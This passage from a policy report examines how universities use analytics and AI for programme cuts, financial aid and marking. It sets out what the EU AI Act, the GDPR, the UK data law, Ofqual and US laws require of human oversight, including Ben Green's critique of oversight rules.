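Portland State involved its staff more than many universities do. It trained selected faculty to use the software, let them keep access to the dashboards and asked every programme for a written self-study. Leaders promised in Portland State University's *Plan for Institutional Vitality and Organizational Transformation (PIVOT)* (2025) that the reports would not serve as "ranking mechanisms or final verdicts". But Kinsella writes that administrators described no rubric for turning the scores and self-studies into a decision. Staff could therefore see the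 colours on the dashboards but did not know how much weight they carried in the decision.

In July 2026 the university announced 36 layoffs and the closure of two departments, University Studies and Conflict Resolution (Willamette Week, *Portland State University proceeds with 36 layoffs*, 2026). Its president had said that the programme review, financial analysis and feedback all informed her recommendations (Portland State University, *Update for Students*), but nobody outside the process can tell what the software contributed.

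The case for cutting at all also rested on a forecast. The university projected a $35 million deficit by assuming a particular number of credit hours and tuition increases of 5% a year. OPB (2026) reported that leaders planned a smaller university to match conservative enrolment forecasts. If the cuts put students off, enrolment will fall and the forecast will look right. The faculty union wanted to invest in growth, noting that the university spent about 17% as much on marketing as comparable institutions. The president agreed to spend more, but nobody will know what enrolment would have been without the cuts.

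### Financial aid and workload

Software can also guide financial aid. In a hypothetical example, a university charges $20,000 in tuition and has one $5,000 scholarship to offer. The scholarship would raise a well-off applicant's chance of enrolling from 20% to 30%, and the expected revenue from $4,000 to $4,500. For a poorer applicant, who would still be far short of the money needed, the chance would rise from 10% to 12%, but the expected revenue would fall from $2,000 to $1,800. Software that maximises revenue would give the scholarship to the well-off applicant. A university that wanted to help poorer students would need to give the software a different objective.

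Measures of efficiency can affect workload too. Nebraska's measures included credit hours per full-time teacher, which rise when classes get bigger. The statistics department had already enlarged sections of one course from 30–45 students to 80, saving about $200,000, but the university's data ended too early to include the change.

There is little evidence on AI in university strategy. Neither Nebraska nor Portland State let an AI choose which departments to close, and many of the detailed criticisms come from people whose own jobs or colleagues' jobs were at risk. There is even less public evidence on how universities use algorithms to allocate aid or teaching.

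### Are software suppliers taking over?

The AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* reports that 71% of respondents to a December 2024 survey of its members said administrations overwhelmingly lead decisions and initiatives on AI. The AAUP invited 5,000 randomly chosen members and received about 500 replies from nearly 200 campuses. Because only one in ten replied, the results could overstate discontent, and the AAUP says they don't necessarily represent its members or academic workers generally. The question was also about adopting AI, not about using it to decide which departments to close.

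In *Governing Artificial intelligence in the Higher Education Sector*, a European Trade Union Institute volume, Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues that authority is moving from universities and their staff to private technology companies. Suppliers build analytics and AI assistants into products that universities already use, often without consultation. In one chapter, she and Martina di Ridolfo add that universities adopt AI to improve their metrics, which makes those metrics more important and pushes aside work that is hard to measure.

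This fits Portland State, where a supplier's definition of demand shaped what staff saw before they began their self-studies. It fits Nebraska less well. Academic Analytics advises universities in its guidelines not to use its data to punish faculty or deprive departments of resources. UNL's leaders ignored that advice and gained authority from the index by using it to help choose closures. Universities can also leave a supplier. Georgetown announced in 2016 that it would drop Academic Analytics.

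Defenders of analytics can reply that the old methods were often worse. In earlier rounds of cuts at UNL, each dean received a savings target and decided how to meet it, and the committee thinks their methods probably varied widely. Cutting every department by the same percentage preserves past favouritism, because overfunded departments stay overfunded. Better analysis might even save programmes. Gray Associates, which makes Gray DI, says that in most of the cuts it has analysed, revenue fell further than costs, partly because students take courses outside their major. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but its point about shared courses is sound.

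Scores can also make a decision easier to challenge. Because leaders had written down some of their metrics, Nebraska's statisticians could find faults in them, whereas no one can recalculate a dean's private preference. But scores have this advantage only if people can see the data in time to correct it.

### What a governing body needs to stay in charge

A governing body should agree on its objectives before it sees any scores. UNL wanted to serve the whole state and rejoin the AAU, but none of its metrics covered outreach, and some departments that ranked highly against AAU peers were on the closure list. If the board had first agreed how much each goal mattered, it could have looked for these gaps before any departments were on the list.

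It also needs to see the alternatives that leaders rejected, including mergers and keeping the department open. For each one, leaders should estimate the savings, lost revenue and effect on enrolment, and explain why they rejected it. A single forecast that assumes the cuts will go ahead isn't enough.

Someone independent of management should have the data and the model, and be able to rerun the calculations. One useful test of a programme ranking is to change its weights. Suppose ten of 100 programmes rank lowest. If eight of them stay in the bottom ten under every reasonable set of weights, the ranking is fairly stable. If only three do, the other seven are there because of the chosen weights. If a forecasting model is too complex to follow, the board can still compare the model's past forecasts with actual enrolment. The university has to secure access to the data and the model in the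 contract, before it buys the software. The AAUP also proposes that faculty, staff and students elect a committee that could challenge purchases and have harmful contracts cancelled.

Boards should also check how their own advisers use AI. UNL's planning committee received 2,938 comments on the proposed cuts, and its minutes record a proposal to categorise and summarise them with Microsoft Copilot. A summary could easily drop the one comment that identifies a mistake in the data, so someone would still need to read the comments.

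Finally, a named person must answer for the choice. At Nebraska, that person was Chancellor Rodney Bennett, who proposed the closures, and the Faculty Senate voted to consider a motion of no confidence in him (Nebraska Public Media's *UNL Chancellor reveals final budget reduction plan, cutting four programs*). Consistent reasons were harder to get. The UNL Department of Earth and Atmospheric Sciences (2025) complained that the justification read out at its hearing differed from the one it had received in September. A board could require the person responsible to give reasons for each closure that would still make sense without the score, and to explain why any low-scoring programmes should stay open. Leaders would then have to justify following the ranking as fully as departing from it.

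## What human involvement does the law require?

Laws on automated decisions mostly protect individuals. A student can use them to challenge a mark, and an applicant can use them to challenge a rejection, but the laws give a department little help in challenging a forecast that its courses will lose money.

The EU's AI Act bases a university's duties on what its software is for, while data protection law bases them on whether a person really took part in the decision. England's exam regulator separately requires a person to judge the work. The same way of marking may therefore be lawful in the UK and unlawful in the EU.

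### What the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts extra duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended in July 2026, lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or can access
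- watching for prohibited behaviour during tests

In employment, the list includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance. It would cover software that ranks applicants for a lectureship.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the list to particular tools. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

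| Tool | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests or assignments that count towards a final result | High-risk |
| Writes progress reports that a teacher later uses to set grades | High-risk |
| Corrects a student's pronunciation, with no effect on grades | Not on the list |
| Checks homework for plagiarism | Not on the list |
| Calculates a weighted average of marks that teachers have given | On the list, but exempt |
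| Flags unusual patterns in a teacher's past grading for a person to review | On the list, but exempt |

Plagiarism software falls outside the list because the list covers monitoring during tests, not work that students write at home. An AI-writing detector would probably fall outside it for the same reason, although a falsely accused student can lose a qualification. The draft also leaves out "learning analytics platforms" that track students' progress and inform teachers. Wisconsin's dropout scores might therefore have been left out too, since counsellors used them to decide whom to help.

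### A grade for the teacher to confirm

A supplier might argue that its tool only prepares the ground for a teacher's decision. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, provided it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
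- performs a preparatory task

The supplier makes this assessment itself, but must document it and register the system.

A tool that proposes a grade doesn't qualify as preparatory. The European Commission treats an output as preparatory only if it is general information, such as a reference to the relevant rules, and not a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. A supplier can't take the tool off the list by telling teachers to approve each grade, because human involvement doesn't change what the tool is for. If a teacher's approval did take it off the list, the duties meant to make that approval meaningful would never apply.

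The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people. Such a system is always high-risk, even if it only performs a preparatory task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance or likely behaviour. Software that predicts from school records how well each applicant will do therefore cannot be exempt, though software that only sorts applications into undergraduate and postgraduate can be.

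In the most accurate arrangement in the earlier marking example, a lecturer and an AI marked separately, and a second lecturer reread the essays on which they differed. Even this arrangement would probably count as high-risk, because the AI evaluated every essay, whereas the exempt review tool may only compare finished marks with past patterns. A department that uses such a tool to find harsh markers also has to be careful how it uses the results, because the draft's example of an exempt review tool excludes evaluating staff performance, for instance in an annual appraisal.

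The law is harder to apply when lecturers paste essays into a general chatbot, since the supplier may never have designed it for marking. The European Commission would still treat the chatbot as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude such uses. Ruling out marking in the terms of service isn't enough to avoid this if the advertising shows teachers grading with the chatbot. Under Article 25, a university that turns a general system into a marking tool can take on the supplier's duties. This could affect universities whose staff build their own marking assistants, as some did in Jisc's pilot.

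### What suppliers, universities and students must do or can ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

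Article 26 sets duties for the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. A university must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

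These articles cover most of what a meaningful overseer needs. Article 14 deals with information, and Article 26 with competence and authority. Neither mentions time, although a court could treat it as part of "necessary support". No law can guarantee that a person uses these powers, and a warning about automation bias may have little effect. Training didn't solve the problem for the radiologists in the earlier experiment.

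Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to explain how a neural network arrived at a number, which may be impossible. If an AI proposed a mark of 62 and a lecturer confirmed it, the university would have to say so and explain why the work earned that mark. If the lecturer never read the essay, the university could only use the AI's comments to justify the mark.

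Universities have time to prepare. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules for systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, after an amendment moved them from August 2026. According to the Commission's draft, a system already on the market before the Act's cut-off date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. For older systems intended for public authorities, suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, which could matter to state schools and public universities.

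### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

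The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, so the GDPR applies to marking. A mark that decides a degree class could have a significant effect, though a practice quiz rarely would.

Adding a person to the process doesn't necessarily take it outside Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, after drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's staff had taken part, but the court found no proof that their role was much more than symbolic.

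The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

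The court reasoned as follows:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include calculating a score.
2. According to the German court, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case.
3. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had the information, and the bank generally would not have it.
4. Therefore the score is itself an automated decision when another organisation "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract.

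The closest parallel at a university is a supplier that scores job applicants. If the university almost never interviews anyone with a low score, the supplier may already have made the decision. The judgment applies less clearly to marking, because the university usually controls both the AI's mark and the lecturer's approval, so a student knows whom to ask. A court could still use similar reasoning to find that a department that nearly always adopts the AI's mark has automated its marking.

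In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not have been enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the person may see. Houston's teachers had no comparable way to see the equations behind their scores.

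### The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. They came into force in February 2026.

- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.
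- Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated, including those that use sensitive data. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

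The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes the change as a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. A British university can therefore automate a mark without meeting one of the old exceptions, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. It has much less freedom to automate decisions on requests for extra time because of illness, since the medical evidence is sensitive data.

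The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. The guidance shows how the regulator intends to apply the law, but a court could read the law differently. Under the draft, human involvement must be active, and the reviewer must be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count, because that happens before there is a case to decide. So a lecturer doesn't take part in deciding a particular student's mark by writing the rubric and the prompt. Many employers in the ICO's recruitment study would probably not meet the draft's requirements either.

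The draft also covers decisions that affect some people more than others. A drop of three marks may change nothing for a student on 66 but deprive a student on 71 of a First. The ICO encourages organisations to offer the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell in advance who will be significantly affected.

### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

In September 2023, Ofqual told all awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker breaks its regulations. This rule applies to GCSEs, A levels and the other qualifications Ofqual regulates in England, but not to university degrees. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require a human judgement in marking, and that AI's potential for bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency could make results unfair. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Bauckham gave MPs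 another reason in January 2026, which is that AI marking is hard to challenge.

Better technology could answer the objection about accuracy, but the requirement for human judgement would remain unless Ofqual changed it. Ofqual has left that possible by describing its approach as precautionary and saying it would need more evidence before accepting a sole AI marker. It distinguishes AI from software that follows a marking scheme fully set by human experts and cannot adapt beyond it, so a program that checks answers against a fixed key does not raise the same problem.

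The requirement for human involvement rests on Ofqual's definition of an assessor. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes this definition, which describes a person who marks or reviews marking, using criteria to "make judgements" about what a student has achieved. The awarding organisation applies the rule to its own marking and to work that schools and colleges mark themselves. A teacher could meet the definition by reviewing an AI's mark, but not by approving it unread, because that involves no judgement.

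The rule also limits how far an exam board can automate marking. The e-Assessment Association describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks on more than 91% of responses, and the system sent lower-confidence responses to people. In a regulated English exam, this system would break the rule if no person judged the remaining responses.

Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy paper on 16 July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to an announcement reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* from BATOD, the British association of teachers of deaf children. The main change is in emphasis. Ofqual (2024) now introduces the policy with AI's potential to improve efficiency and support growth, alongside its risks, and lists the business secretary among the ministers who requested it. *The implications of Ofqual’s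 AI policy update for digital assessment*, from RM, which sells exam software, adds that supervising remote exams with AI alone still appears incompatible with the requirements.

In the same month, Bauckham said that AI could cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system, but that "we must remain in charge" (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

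In November 2026, JCQ issued advice that lets teachers use AI to help mark coursework. According to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, JCQ says AI must never be the "sole or primary means" of marking. This is stricter than a ban on sole marking, because it seems to rule out letting AI set the mark while a teacher only glances at it. Will Van Reyk, a director of innovation at a London school, objected that teachers had no training for this and could use any chatbot they liked. Neither JCQ's wording nor Ofqual's rule specifies how much of the work a teacher must read.

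### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal rule requiring a person to review an AI's mark. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents and adult students seek correction of inaccurate education records. They can use it to correct a 62 recorded as a 26, but not to argue that an essay deserved a 68. Staff at public institutions may have a constitutional right to a fair procedure. Houston's teachers relied on this right.

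A 2024 California law requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2025. These laws prevent a college from appointing a chatbot as the instructor, but they don't specify how much of the marking the instructor must do.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its score is the sole basis for the decision, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that says its managers weigh the score among other things may therefore avoid the audit. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found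 published audits for only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

New York's approach is almost the opposite of the AI Act's. Human involvement can take a tool out of the New York law's scope, which gives employers a reason to exaggerate how much humans are involved.

### A lecturer who approves one mark a minute

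Suppose an AI marks 120 essays that count towards a degree, each 2,000 words long. A lecturer approves the marks at a rate of one a minute and changes two. She has the authority to change any mark, but could not have read the essays at that speed.

| Rule | What it depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | What the tool is for | High-risk, just as it would be if she read every essay |
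| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Whether her involvement is more than a token | A solely automated decision, which needs one of the three exceptions |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Whether her involvement is meaningful | A solely automated decision, which the university can make with safeguards |

Under the AI Act, the university would have trouble showing that it gave the reviewer the support she needed. If the supplier's instructions required reviewers to read the work, the university would also breach its duty to follow those instructions. Its logs could be evidence against the university if they recorded when she approved each mark.

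The GDPR result depends on the mark having a significant effect, which is likely if it helps decide a degree class. The university would struggle to show that automation is necessary, because its lecturers can mark the essays. Consent would also be doubtful, because a student may not feel free to refuse. The university would have to change the process unless a national law authorised it. On the earlier assumptions, the lecturer would need 34 hours to read every essay and check the comments.

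In the UK, the university could keep the two-hour process if it told students what had happened and gave them a real chance to challenge their marks. Six 20-minute reviews would raise the total to only four hours. But if the AI had put 20% of the essays in the wrong band, 24 students would have the wrong result. The six reviews could correct at most six of those results, and students who didn't realise their marks were too low would get no help.

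Ofqual's rule would not apply to these essays because they count towards a degree. If they were A-level coursework, the process would probably break the rule, and it would be even harder to reconcile with JCQ's advice.

A minute can be enough to review each AI mark if the lecturer marked the essays herself the day before. She could compare the AI's mark with her own, and her judgement would still decide the result. A minute may also be enough for a three-line answer. Regulators therefore need to look at what the reviewer did before seeing the AI's mark, as well as how long the review took.

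### Can oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks laws like these rely on people to do something they usually can't. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies from different countries. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. His argument runs:

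1. These policies rely on people to notice an algorithm's errors and correct them.
2. Experiments show that people often fail to do so, and sometimes override the algorithm when it is right.
3. Officials and suppliers can still point to the overseer as proof that the system is safe.
4. The policies therefore help to legitimise flawed algorithms, while the people who chose them escape responsibility.

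Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would move the main check to before an organisation adopts an algorithm. A public agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved the justification.

The Greek and Singapore experiments support much of his second step, but their reviewers could see the suggested mark before judging the work. The evidence counts much less against having lecturers mark first, which none of the laws requires.

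Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules at least make clear who is responsible. Without them, the university might blame the software for a student's wrong mark, and the supplier might blame the university for choosing to use it. A legal duty gives the student someone to hold to account, even if the overseer misses most errors. It can also give a lecturer grounds to refuse an impossible workload.

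This reply works only if the duty falls on the university rather than the lecturer. If the university's rules only require the lecturer to check every mark, she can become a moral crumple zone, blamed for problems caused by a timetable she didn't set. Article 26 is better because it makes the university responsible for giving her the competence, authority and support to do the job. The EU and UK data protection duties also fall on the university.

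The AI Act requires part of what Green proposes. Under Article 27, public bodies and private organisations providing public services must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, and describe how people will oversee them. But they don't have to show that the overseers catch errors, and they don't have to ask the public for approval. A university could test whether its overseers catch errors by planting wrong marks in a trial before it signs the contract. It could then publish the results and let an academic board with student members decide whether to go ahead.
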